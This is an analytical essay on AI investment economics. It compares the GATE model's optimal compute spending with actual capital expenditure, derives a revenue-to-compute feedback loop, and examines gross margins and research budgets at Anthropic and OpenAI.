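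A two-year example with made-up numbers shows how the amount is chosen. AI earns only $0.1 trillion in the first year. Compute bought in that year for I trillion dollars produces 4.2 × √I trillion in the second year and is then worthless. The square root stands for diminishing returns. The planner buys compute until the last dollar earns exactly the required return r, which means

2.1/√I = 1 + r

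At r = 5%, I is $4 trillion. It produces $8.4 trillion a year later, which is worth $8 trillion today, so the planner gains $4 trillion by spending 40 times what AI currently earns. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Spending in the first year |
|---|---|
| Required return of 5% | $4 trillion |
| Required return of 40% | $2.25 trillion |
| 5%, with a 50% chance that the compute produces nothing | $1 trillion |
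| 5%, but the investor keeps only a tenth of the gains | $0.04 trillion |
| All first-year AI revenue and no outside money | $0.1 trillion |

In the last row, another dollar of compute would have produced $6.60 a year later, but nobody is allowed to provide that dollar up front. This is the basic argument for letting capital markets finance compute. But the fourth row shows that an investor who keeps a small part of the gains may spend even less than a revenue rule would allow.

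### The results and actual spending

In the results published with *GATE* in March 2025, investment in compute rises above 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level at the time. With the model's starting output of $110 trillion, 10% is $11 trillion a year, and a fiftieth of that is $220 billion, close to the model's starting value of $200 billion. Epoch AI based that starting value on spending by major AI firms of about $50 billion a quarter in 2024.

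With the default settings, the plan immediately puts about 20% of world output into AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho later put the optimum for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 24% of output. Both figures cover all AI investment, so they aren't directly comparable with the 10% for compute.

Newton's total for the 2025 capital expenditure of five large technology companies is $431 billion, or 0.4% of the model's world output. The model's optimum for that year was 58 times as large. The companies plan to spend $775 billion in 2026, or 0.7%. Newton's total leaves out many other companies, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Spending would have to rise about 14-fold from the 2026 plans even to reach $11 trillion, which would take four to five years if it kept growing by 80% a year.

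The model's growth predictions are just as far from experience. Potlogea and Ho report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to automate about 50% to 70% of tasks. Under the model's default settings, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

### What the planner can do and investors can't

The planner knows from the start how much compute each task will take and that AI will eventually be able to do all of them, but real investors know neither. In the two-year example, a 50% chance of failure cut spending by three quarters, although the size of the reduction depends on how quickly returns diminish.

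The planner also counts every benefit, whoever receives it. If AI makes medicine cheaper, the planner values patients' savings as much as a laboratory's profit. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, notes that a market could reach the same result if it had a complete set of contracts and if inventors were paid for the spillovers from their research. He adds that the paper doesn't claim such markets for research exist.

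*GATE* treats training as a fixed cost, because a laboratory can copy a trained model any number of times without training it again. If competition pushed the price of using AI down to the cost of running it, the owner of the chips would earn a return, but no revenue would be left to cover the cost of training. Private investors would therefore fund the training runs that GATE's planner chooses only if the laboratory had some market power or another way to charge for the model.

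Competition could also push spending too high. Golub suggests that firms may overinvest in research to improve their chance of becoming the monopolist when the winner takes most of the profit. Firms also don't bear all the harm from political instability or dangerous uses of AI. The planner's budget is therefore not always an upper limit on what private firms would spend, or on what would be good for the world.

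Finally, the planner has no creditors. In a single laboratory's budget identity, most of this spending would be external finance, F, with shareholders and lenders accepting years of losses. *GATE* contains no laboratories, interest rates or prices, so it can't represent a lender who refuses to lend or a loan that falls due before AI becomes profitable. If the planner spends too much, households consume less, but nobody goes bankrupt. In models with bankruptcy risk, a firm that correctly predicts AI's eventual value can still fail because it invested too early.

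### Options that lower investment

*GATE* includes three optional settings that make the planner's world less ideal.

**Spillovers from research.** A firm that improves an algorithm or a chip doesn't capture all the benefit, since competitors learn from it. With this option, the planner counts only a fraction of each dollar spent on research, so it underestimates what research achieves. It makes its entire plan on that basis and doesn't revise it when research turns out better than expected. When Potlogea and Ho had the planner count only a tenth of research spending, investment in 2025 barely changed. This is probably partly because, with an exponent of 0.14, dividing research spending by ten lowers the growth it produces by only 28%. The option doesn't affect purchases of chips, although a company that buys chips for training may also be unable to capture the full value of its model.

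**Uncertainty about automation.** The planner no longer knows whether AI will ever be able to do every task, and gives a probability to each of several possible ceilings. Once AI passes a ceiling, the planner rules it out and rescales the remaining probabilities. For example, the planner might start with a 50% chance that AI stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance of full automation. When AI passes the halfway point, the last two probabilities become 60% and 40%. (Epoch AI's documentation divides the rejected 50% equally and gets 55% and 45%, which doesn't follow from the paper's formula.)

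This option has a much larger effect. When Potlogea and Ho combined the spillover setting with an even chance that AI would automate only 30% of tasks or all of them, initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion.

However, Epoch AI explains that the highest ceiling the planner considers possible is always the real one in the simulation. The planner accounts for the risk that AI will stall at 30%, but the simulation never shows this happening. It therefore leaves out the case that would matter most to a lender, in which AI stalls after trillions of dollars have been spent on data centres.

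**Frictions in the labour market.** By default, workers move freely from automated tasks to the remaining ones. The alternative option assumes that nobody ever changes tasks, so the tasks that AI can't do limit output more. This reduces the value of partial automation and therefore the return on early investment. Potlogea and Ho report that with all three options switched on, world output still grows 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

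Users can also make the adjustment costs steeper or tax hardware, either of which makes each chip more expensive. They can raise the discount rate too, which makes later gains worth less today.

### Criticism from both sides

Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as forecasts. It recommends using the model for broad patterns and warns that the solution method can give unreliable answers for some settings. When Epoch released GATE, it acknowledged that the immediate 20% share was unrealistic and linked this to the assumption that AI can replace people at every task without robots or other equipment. The model also leaves out shortages of training data, which would slow automation, and progress in technologies other than AI, which would speed up growth.

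Ryan Greenblatt, a reviewer familiar with AI forecasting, thinks the model's forecasts are far too conservative. Its 95th-percentile scenario is much slower than his median expectation. He objects that the model in effect leaves out AI that is faster or more capable than any human researcher, and so omits much of what such AI could contribute to research and to building chip factories.

Greenblatt also objects that the planner divides compute between training and running AI and leaves none for research experiments, which he believes use more compute than either. Software research has its own budget in the model, but it starts at only $5 billion a year, which Epoch AI calculated as 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each. Tom's Hardware's estimate for Anthropic implies that the company spent about $6 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 alone. The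 model is therefore a poor guide to how a laboratory divides its spending, even if its total for the world were right.

Potlogea and Ho reply that critics have found some omissions that would lower the model's growth forecasts and others that would raise them. Sceptics point to robotics, market power and the slow spread of new technology, while other researchers think AI could improve its own algorithms very quickly without much more hardware. Potlogea and Ho also don't want to keep adding obstacles until the results look plausible, because the model would then only produce the answer they had chosen. They conclude that growth above 30% a year is possible but far from certain.

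That reply works better for growth than for investment, because a model with errors in both directions can still be wrong by a factor of 50 about spending in its first year.

### What the gap shows

Potlogea and Ho say they don't entirely know why the model's optimum is so far above actual spending. As possible reasons, they mention spillovers, uncertainty, the cost of robots, fear of regulation or heavy taxes, and people's tendency to expect things to stay normal. They also accept that investors may see flaws in the model. Even so, they treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI might do.

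The evidence seems weak for 2025. The planner spends $25 trillion because output is about to surge, but Potlogea and Ho themselves reject the timing of that surge. If 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely, a budget that depends on it is hard to defend. The high cost of building quickly also raises the dollar figure without adding many chips. Errors in the model probably explain most of the gap in the first years.

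Investor disbelief is also part of the explanation. The planner's formula implies that people who expected consumption to grow 23% a year would demand a return of about 38% on their savings. Long-term interest rates in rich countries are far below that, so savers as a group don't expect the default path, though they could be mistaken.

Underinvestment in the strict sense means that investors spend less than the planner despite having the same expectations, because much of the gain would go to other people. This surely happens to some extent, since customers and competitors benefit from AI without paying for all of it. But the spillover option tests only the underinvestment that comes from research, and *GATE* has no firms whose share of the gains users can adjust.

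The later years are harder to judge because the large technology companies' rapidly rising budgets fit several explanations. A planner who was unsure how far automation could go would raise spending as AI passed each possible ceiling. Investors who were losing their doubts would also raise spending, as would companies that had wanted more chips all along but had to wait for factories to make them.

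## The loop from capability to revenue to compute within one firm

The planner in *GATE* can spend trillions of dollars before AI earns anything, but a laboratory with no reserves and no outside money can spend only what its customers pay. Better models raise its sales, and the sales pay for more compute, which it uses to build better models. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* describes the company's business as this kind of cycle. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in a January 2026 post quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* that "revenue funds the next leap". Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories' budgets still depend largely on what investors expect, so OpenAI does not rely on revenue alone. The loop is easier to understand, though, without investors.

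While the laboratory's AI is useful to customers but can't yet replace its researchers, the model assumes that the staff improve the algorithms at a steady pace.

### The growth formula

Let research compute spending be a share s of last year's revenue. Better chips and algorithms multiply the effective compute that a fixed budget buys by a each year. Revenue is proportional to E^ε, where ε is the revenue elasticity, the percentage rise in revenue that goes with a 1% rise in effective compute. With c and k as constants,

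Eₜ = c × aᵗ × s × Rₜ₋₁

Rₜ = k × Eₜ^ε

Dividing each equation by the same equation for the year before removes c, k and s:

growth in E = a × last year's growth in R

growth in R = (growth in E)^ε

Growth here is a factor, so 2 means doubling. If revenue grows by the same factor g every year, then g = (a × g)^ε, and solving for g gives

g = a^(ε/(1 − ε))

Suppose a is 4, close to the product of the usual estimates for chips (1.3) and algorithms (3), and ε is 0.5. A laboratory spends a quarter of the previous year's revenue on research compute, and its revenue has just risen from $10 billion to $40 billion. Its research compute budget then rises from $2.5 billion to $10 billion. Each dollar also buys four times as much effective compute as a year earlier, so E rises 16-fold. Revenue rises by a factor of 4, the square root of 16, to $160 billion, and it quadruples again the next year by the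 same process.

The table adds two other values of ε. The last column starts from revenue of $50 billion and uses *GATE*'s figure of $110 trillion for world output.

| ε | Revenue growth with flat spending | Revenue growth with the loop | Growth in E with the loop | Time until revenue equals world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x a year | 1.8x | 7.2x | 13 years |
| 0.5 | 2x | 4x | 16x | 5.6 years |
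| 0.8 | 3x | 256x | 1,024x | 1.4 years |

When ε is below 1, the loop amplifies progress in chips and algorithms but can't replace it. Without that progress (a = 1), revenue would settle at a fixed level. The loop multiplies growth, measured in doublings a year, by 1/(1 − ε), which is 2 when ε is 0.5 and 5 when ε is 0.8. A small error in ε can therefore change growth a lot. If ε is 0.6 instead of 0.5, revenue grows 8x a year instead of 4x.

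The reinvestment share s doesn't appear in the formula. A laboratory that permanently doubles s gets more revenue, but its growth rate eventually returns to where it was. With ε at 0.5, revenue is 41% above its old path in the first year, 68% above it in the second, and eventually double it. If the laboratory doubles its research compute for only one year, perhaps with outside money, the gain fades from 41% in the first year to 19% in the second and 9% in the third.

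At an ε of exactly 1, each year's revenue growth factor is *a* times the previous year's. After a year of flat sales, revenue would grow 4x, then 16x, then 64x, so there is no steady rate. Above 1, the formula still gives a steady rate, but it is a rate of decline (at 1.5, revenue falls 64-fold each year), and a firm that does slightly better moves further from that rate every year.

Even then, revenue stays finite at every date, because each trip round the loop takes a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that, in AI research generally, growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time per loop rapidly approaches zero. That is unlikely for a revenue loop, which includes building data centres and signing up customers.

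### Why an elasticity of 0.8 can't last

If revenue grew 256x a year, a laboratory with $50 billion of revenue would have $12.8 trillion a year later, and about 30 times world output the year after that. Its spending on compute would also rise 256-fold in the first year, and each dollar would buy 1.3 times as much, so it would need over 300 times as much computing capacity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3x a year. A laboratory that started with 1% of the world's capacity would therefore need all of it within a year.

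An elasticity of 0.8 could still hold for a short time. Growth approaches its steady rate slowly when ε is high. From a flat start, it would be 3x in the first year, 7x in the second and 15x in the third, and a laboratory could complete those early years before reaching a limit.

One such limit is demand. Suppose revenue can't exceed some ceiling M, and ε is proportional to the fraction of M that remains, so that ε = 0.8 × (1 − R/M). When revenue is a quarter of M, ε is 0.6 and the formula gives growth of 8x a year. At half of M it gives 2.5x, and at nine tenths only 1.13x. These figures are approximate, because ε changes before growth can settle. Better models may raise the ceiling by doing new kinds of work, but probably not fast enough to keep ε at 0.8. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, uses $5 trillion as a hypothetical figure for everything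 customers spend on AI software and services in 2036. Even at 4x a year, a laboratory with $50 billion of revenue would pass that in less than three and a half years.

### How much a profit-seeking firm would spend

A laboratory can also choose s. Suppose it has a gross margin of m. If it raises research compute by 1%, revenue rises by ε%, and the laboratory keeps a fraction m of the extra money. To get the most profit, it should keep adding compute until

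research compute spending = m × ε × this year's revenue

With m at 0.6 and ε at 0.5, that is 30% of this year's revenue. But if revenue is growing 4x a year, it is also 120% of last year's revenue. A fast-growing laboratory can therefore use outside money profitably even when its business makes a profit.

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) works out this decision in more detail for a laboratory with no competitors. Each customer has a minimum quality that a model must reach to be useful to them. A better model meets more customers' minimums, so the laboratory can charge more per token (a short piece of text, the unit in which laboratories measure use). Quality depends on the size of the model and the amount of training data, which have to grow together. The laboratory chooses both, along with how many tokens to sell, to maximize profit.

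The crucial assumption is how quickly demand levels off as quality improves, which Hao and Merrill describe with a parameter γ. The highest price anyone would pay rises only with the logarithm of quality at γ = 0, but in proportion to quality at γ = −1, their most generous case. In that case, better quality raises both the price and the number of tokens sold, so revenue grows with the square of quality. Quality grows roughly with training compute to the power 0.15, so ε is about 0.3 when serving costs are small, and the loop formula gives revenue growth of 1.8x a year.

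Hao and Merrill find that at γ = 0, profit-optimal training spending can grow by at most 4.11x a year. They compare this with observed growth of 5x and conclude that laboratories are scaling too fast unless γ is about −0.77 or lower.

Two conversions in that comparison look wrong, and they work in opposite directions. The 4.11x limit is in dollars, but the 5x is growth in computation, which is about 3.65x in dollars after adjusting for cheaper chips. Hao and Merrill also let better algorithms multiply quality by 1.7 a year, but under their own scaling law, the threefold efficiency gain they cite would raise quality by a factor of only about 1.18. With both changes, the limit is about 1.9x at γ = 0 and 2.9x at γ = −1. This strengthens their conclusion, because actual spending grows faster than any version of their demand curve supports.

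Laboratories aren't necessarily overspending, because they may be racing each other or expecting AI to improve its own successors, and the model excludes both. Hao and Merrill add that someone who thinks AI is exceptionally transformative could assume that demand rises faster than quality. But under their model, current budgets are hard to explain as a monopolist's ordinary response to paying customers.

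### From better models to more revenue

Customers take time to buy new capability. Friar herself sees a "mismatch" between what AI can do and the value companies get from it (Estrada 2026, *There’s a ‘mismatch’ between AI’s abilities and the value companies are capturing*). Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Peterson explains that many kinds of use grow only as customers connect models to their own systems and redesign their work. Laboratories now pay for some of these changes themselves. Anthropic, for example, has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who will build systems alongside customers.

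If customers take an extra year to adopt each model, the steady growth rate stays the same, because every round of the loop comes equally late. But the laboratory eventually falls 1/(1 − ε) years behind, or two years when ε is 0.5, because lower sales mean less compute, which leads to weaker models and lower sales again.

Competition can lower the growth rate itself. Let b be the factor by which the revenue from a given level of effective compute changes each year because of rivals and price cuts. The formula becomes

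g = (b × a^ε)^(1/(1 − ε))

The loop amplifies losses as much as gains. With a at 4 and ε at 0.5, a 30% yearly loss (b = 0.7) cuts annual revenue growth from 4x to about 2x. If b is 0.5, revenue stops growing, even though the laboratory's effective compute still rises 4x a year.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that how quickly rivals erode a lead depends on what customers value. It compares a leading laboratory, whose budget grows exponentially, with a developer whose budget stays flat. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The gap between them eventually closes on measures of performance that have an upper limit, such as 100% accuracy, but it can last or widen on measures that have none.

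Suppose the leader and a rival both start with a 10% error rate, and effective compute grows 16x a year for the leader and 4x for the rival. Fogelson and colleagues use an estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. After three years, the leader makes errors on 2.8% of tasks and the rival on 5.3%. After ten years, the rates are 0.14% and 1.2%. By then, a customer who only needs a good success rate has little reason to pay extra for the leader's model, but one for whom each error is expensive still sees about eight times as many errors from the rival's cheaper model. The leader can also keep winning contracts that go entirely to the best model, however small its advantage.

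Fogelson and colleagues argue that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue rises fast enough to justify the cost, which they think it has done so far. If the revenue from scaling is limited, the gap in compute between leaders and followers may also shrink. In the loop model, ε then falls towards zero, revenue levels off, and the leader's research budget becomes flat, like everyone else's.

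When a laboratory halves its price, usage has to more than double before revenue rises, and the extra usage takes up more serving compute. If usage rises by only 60%, revenue falls by a fifth. *Building abundant intelligence* discusses a price cut for one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and argues that cheaper AI makes more work worth doing. Usage can grow quickly. Peterson cites a roughly fourfold rise in output tokens in nine months at firms that already used ChatGPT Enterprise. But that figure measures use under subscriptions, so it doesn't show how much revenue grew.

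### From revenue to research compute, and back to better models

Revenue doesn't always become research compute, because customers need the same chips. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a laboratory uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research, and 45% to serve customers. If it can't get more chips this year and moves 10% of the total from customers to capability research, its capability research compute rises by 20%, but its capacity to serve customers falls by 22%. If paying customers were already using all of the capacity set aside for them and prices didn't change, the laboratory would lose 22% of its sales now. With ε at 0.5, the extra research would eventually raise revenue by only about 10%.

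That calculation changes if customers can't use all the compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) sets an upper limit on the share of a laboratory's compute that can serve customers. Moving chips above that limit to research loses no sales. The laboratory's own software agents also use some of its compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

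If training data run short, additional compute may also improve models less than it used to. In Hao and Merrill's model, a laboratory that has used all its data can't profitably make its model larger without more data. Cheaper chips then reduce its optimal training budget, because the same training run costs less. Revenue can keep rising for other reasons, but spending it on larger runs no longer brings in much.

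### The strength of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues have a general method for calculating the strength of such loops. For each link, they calculate how much a 1% rise in one quantity raises the next, then multiply the results. In the revenue loop, training compute raises capability and capability raises revenue, so the product corresponds to ε in the simple model. If it's above 1, the loop can speed up without more researchers or other outside help.

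In the same paper, a growing business gains more data as well as more revenue, and the data improves its models. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, likewise says that usage gives OpenAI signals for improving its system. Such data strengthens the loop even if the laboratory's compute budget stays the same.

The paper also covers AI that helps with research directly, and its numerical estimate is for that loop alone. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimate has three parts:

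- Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year, so a 1% rise in effort goes with about a 1% rise in efficiency.
- A 1% rise in effective compute adds about 0.065 points to the index, or 15 points for every tenfold rise.
- Research would therefore accelerate by itself if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from AI. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, this is about 9% a point. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the research loop appears to be below the threshold, though getting stronger. In a 2026 note for METR, which evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

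The revenue loop has a similar threshold. Assuming data adds nothing, the loop would sustain itself if each point on the index raised revenue by roughly 15%. The paper leaves that estimate to future work.

The paper's result is less reassuring once the loops are added together, because two loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone could do so together. On a scale where 1 is the threshold, 9% a point puts the research loop at about 0.56. An ε of 0.5 adds 0.5 from the revenue loop, for a total of 1.06. If the true speed-up is twofold, the top of the range in METR's own survey of technical workers, the total is only 0.78. Both totals leave out a third term, for revenue that pays for experiments and for AI researchers' computing time. Laboratories haven't published enough about their research spending to estimate that term precisely.

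### Research that needs no sales

The research loop can run inside a laboratory that never releases its model. If AI helps the staff find better algorithms, the next model improves even when revenue is flat. This raises a in the simple formula. If AI doubled the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from 3x to 6x, a would rise from about 4 to about 8, and with ε at 0.5 revenue would grow 8x a year. A modeller who measures ε while this is happening has to separate the effect of revenue from the effect of AI-assisted research, or they will attribute improvements from the research to customers' money.

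The two loops may also depend on different capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI could become very good at optimising training code without becoming much more useful to a hospital or a law firm, in which case research would speed up while sales lagged.

How far the research loop can run without more money for chips depends on whether automated researchers can make progress without more experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to measure this from how AI firms divided their budgets between research compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. If firms shifted heavily towards compute when it became cheaper relative to researchers, that would suggest one can substitute for the other. Cunningham and colleagues regard the results as inconclusive.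 If the two are poor substitutes, a laboratory with thousands of automated researchers would soon have more ideas than it could afford to test, and its progress would again depend on money for chips.

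## How gross margins turn revenue into training budgets

A laboratory that finances research from sales must first pay for serving its customers, so its research budget depends heavily on its gross margin, m. Laboratories and journalists define m in several ways, and the choice of definition can double the figure for the same company in the same year.

### What each margin leaves out

OpenAI's internal "compute margin" is the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. It rose from about 35% in January 2024 to 52% at the end of that year and 70% in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years* (2025), which relays a report in The Information based on an unnamed source.

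A gross margin that counts only the cost of serving paying users leaves out the compute used by free users. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2025 on running models for paying users and about $4 billion on running them for everyone else. On revenue of $13.1 billion, the margin is 66% if only paying users count and about 35% if everyone does. OpenAI has to pay for the chips either way, so a research budget based on the first figure would be about $4 billion too high. The gap is smaller at Anthropic, whose projected 2025 margins were 50% on paying users alone and 47% with free users included, according to The Decoder.

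Partner fees cause a similar problem. By early 2026, 48% of Anthropic's sales came through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% three years earlier, Hindustan Times reports, and the cloud companies keep a fee on each sale. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic books the whole sale as revenue, then pays for the compute and the partner's share. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the value of such sales as revenue and didn't pay for the compute.

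Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud company, which takes a $35 fee, and serving the customer costs $15. (Anthropic's accounts imply roughly this fee, if all its partner fees went to cloud companies.) Anthropic's method counts the fee as sales and marketing, which gives revenue of $100 and a gross margin of 85%, and the laboratory has $50 left for research. OpenAI's old method gives revenue of $20 and a higher gross margin, 100%, but the laboratory has only $20 for research.

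Both companies' measures also leave out training and most salaries.

### Where Anthropic's revenue went

Anthropic's prospectus gives revenue, total compute costs and the cost of revenue, which is the cost of running Claude for paying customers. It doesn't list the cost of research compute. Tom's Hardware estimated this by subtracting the cost of revenue and the most that free access could have cost from total compute costs, which were $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026.

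| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share of 2026 revenue | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn | 100% | Filing |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn | $2.38bn | 15% | Filing |
| Partner fees, sales and marketing | $0.12bn | $3.2bn | 20% | Filing, via press |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | At least $1.20bn | At least $5.93bn | 36% | Press estimate |
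| Salaries and all other costs | $0.9bn | $5.5bn | 34% | Remainder |

Anthropic's gross margin rose from 12% to 85% in a year. It had already passed the 77% that the company once projected for 2028, according to The Decoder. Counting the cost of free access, which was no more than $640 million, would lower the margin to 81%. Tom's Hardware seems to assume that this cost is part of sales and marketing. If free access cost nothing, research compute would be $6.57 billion, so the estimate can't be far wrong unless the cost of revenue includes a lot besides compute.

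The costs in the table add up to about 104% of revenue in 2026, but some of them used no cash. OnlyCFO's *The Anthropic S-1 Is Here!!!* (2026), a newsletter for finance staff, puts the shares that Anthropic gave its employees at $2.2 billion. Without that item, revenue exceeded costs by about $1.5 billion. The business could therefore have paid for $7.4 billion of research compute from revenue, which makes the reinvestment share, s, about 0.46. A year earlier, s was negative because revenue exceeded serving costs by only $0.14 billion, while other costs, before any research compute, came to about $1 billion.

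### Revenue per compute dollar

Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between research and serving customers. If it moved 5% of its first-half compute from research to serving without selling more, its gross margin would fall from 85% to 83%, even though its total spending hadn't changed. Dividing revenue by the whole compute bill gives a ratio that doesn't depend on the split.

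| Quarter | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.37bn | $0.94bn | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79bn | $1.39bn | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38bn | $2.05bn | $0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04bn | $2.95bn | $0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73bn | $3.39bn | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56bn | $5.56bn | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96bn | $9.86bn | $1.72 |

Tom's Hardware takes the $0.40 and $2.08 figures from the prospectus. Most of the other ratios are calculated from totals and growth rates in press reports on the filings.

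Anthropic's compute costs were $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $18.808 billion in the first nine months of the year. These figures come from its amended prospectus of November 2026, as reported in Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PYMNTS (2026) reported revenue of $1.70 per dollar of compute. Some later coverage mentioned compute costs of $14.4 billion, but that is the increase in nine-month costs over the year before, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

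Part of the rise up to the second quarter came from demand that was higher than Anthropic had planned for. The company orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute bill in a given quarter hardly depends on that quarter's sales. When demand suddenly increases, revenue rises but the bill barely changes, which an outsider could easily mistake for better efficiency.

Sacra warns that the ratio isn't a gross margin, because it includes research. To get from one to the other, let ρ be revenue per compute dollar and σ the share of compute that serves paying customers. If compute is the only cost of serving them,

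m = 1 − σ/ρ

In the first half of 2026, revenue per compute dollar (ρ) was 1.82 and σ was 0.27, which gives a gross margin (m) of 85%. In the third quarter, ρ fell to 1.72. At that level, m would be 84% if σ stayed the same and 77% if σ rose to 0.4. The fall in ρ is therefore compatible with almost no change in the gross margin.

The formula can also be used to check outside estimates. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), a private-company data provider, inferred from compute data that Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin was about 44%. With ρ at 2.08, σ would have to be 1.16, meaning that serving customers cost more than the entire compute bill. PitchBook's figure is possible only if it also deducts other costs, such as partner fees.

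### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

OpenAI hasn't published its accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron reported its audited figures for 2025 and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of compute.

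Sevilla and colleagues estimated from press reports, before the audited figures came out, that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on running its models in 2025 and $8.3 billion on research compute. These figures imply that OpenAI earned $0.76 for every dollar of compute. Epoch AI reports testimony that OpenAI would triple its compute spending to $50 billion in 2026, which implies that it spent $16.7 billion in 2025 and earned $0.78 per dollar. Anthropic earned $0.63 per dollar in 2025, so its advantage in 2026 is recent.

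OpenAI spent about 67 cents of each dollar it earned in 2025 on serving paying and free users. The remaining 33 cents would have paid for only half of its research compute, even with no staff costs. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. Sevilla and colleagues leave this payment out of the margin because it reflects OpenAI's particular deal more than the economics of AI models, but it reduces the money available for OpenAI's research from 33 cents to 13.

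### The dispute over training as a cost of sales

Anthropic records the cost of developing models as research, much as software companies record the cost of writing programs. OnlyCFO objects that software companies usually sell a program for years. Models that Anthropic released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80% of its revenue in the third quarter. If the company has to keep replacing its models to keep its customers, training is a regular cost of making sales, and a margin that excludes it overstates the profit on those sales.

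OnlyCFO recalculates the margin for the first half of 2026 with half of research spending included and gets about 55.5%. That implies total research spending, including salaries, of about $9.7 billion. The other research rows below come from the same figure.

| Costs deducted from revenue, first half of 2026 | Share left |
|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 85% |
| Serving, and a tenth of research compute | 82% |
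| Serving, partner fees and marketing | 66% |
| Serving, and half of all research spending | 56% |
| Serving, partner fees, marketing, and half of research spending | 36% |
| Serving, and all research spending | 26% |

The second row counts only final training runs, using the 10% share that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI gives a similar share for the Chinese laboratory MiniMax, about 12%, without counting its video models as final runs. This row is probably too generous, because a laboratory can't plan a successful final run without earlier experiments.

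OnlyCFO calls its choice of half arbitrary, but a figure close to half is defensible because the models a company sells now come from research it did earlier, when its research budget was smaller. Anthropic's research spending rose about fivefold in a year, or 2.2-fold in six months. If each half-year's research produces the models sold in the next half-year, sales in early 2026 depended on about $4.4 billion of earlier research, 45% of what Anthropic was spending by then. Deducting that amount leaves a margin of 59%. The adjustment helps only a company that is growing quickly. If research spending had levelled off, the company would have to deduct all of it, as in the last row.

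The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Customers switch to a new model when it is better for the price, so their switching doesn't show how many would have left Anthropic if it had kept selling the old model for another six months. Some surely would have, since rivals also release new models every few months.

In a takeoff model, m should fairly clearly exclude research compute, because the budget identity already has it on the left-hand side. A modeller who starts from the 56% margin and then calculates how much is left for research subtracts half of the research twice. Partner fees, however, grow with sales and never fund research, so a modeller who wants one number for costs that scale with revenue should use a figure near 66%.

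OnlyCFO's objection still affects the model through the rate at which a laboratory loses revenue when its AI models fall behind. If most of the research budget goes to replacing AI models that customers would otherwise abandon, the laboratory can't cut research in a bad year without losing the sales that pay for it.

### Whether each model repays its own training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks of each model as a separate business with its own profit and loss. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* discusses this argument using an example in which training costs rise from $100 million to $1 billion to $10 billion and each model returns twice its cost.

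A model's return here is its revenue minus serving costs. In the year the first model returns $200 million, the company spends $1 billion training the second and loses $800 million. The next year, the second model returns $2 billion, but the company spends $10 billion training the third and loses $8 billion. Every model makes a profit, yet the company's annual loss grows tenfold. If the company then stopped training new models, the third would return $20 billion with no successor to pay for.

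The argument is a good answer to anyone who takes the company's losses as proof that its models are worthless, but it also implies that sales alone can't finance the scale-up. If each model returns k times its cost, sales can pay for a successor that costs at most k times as much. If k is 2 and each model costs ten times as much as the last, sales pay for a fifth of the next model and investors pay for the rest. Dubach also doubts that k would stay at 2 if free models caught up within six months, or as training became more expensive.

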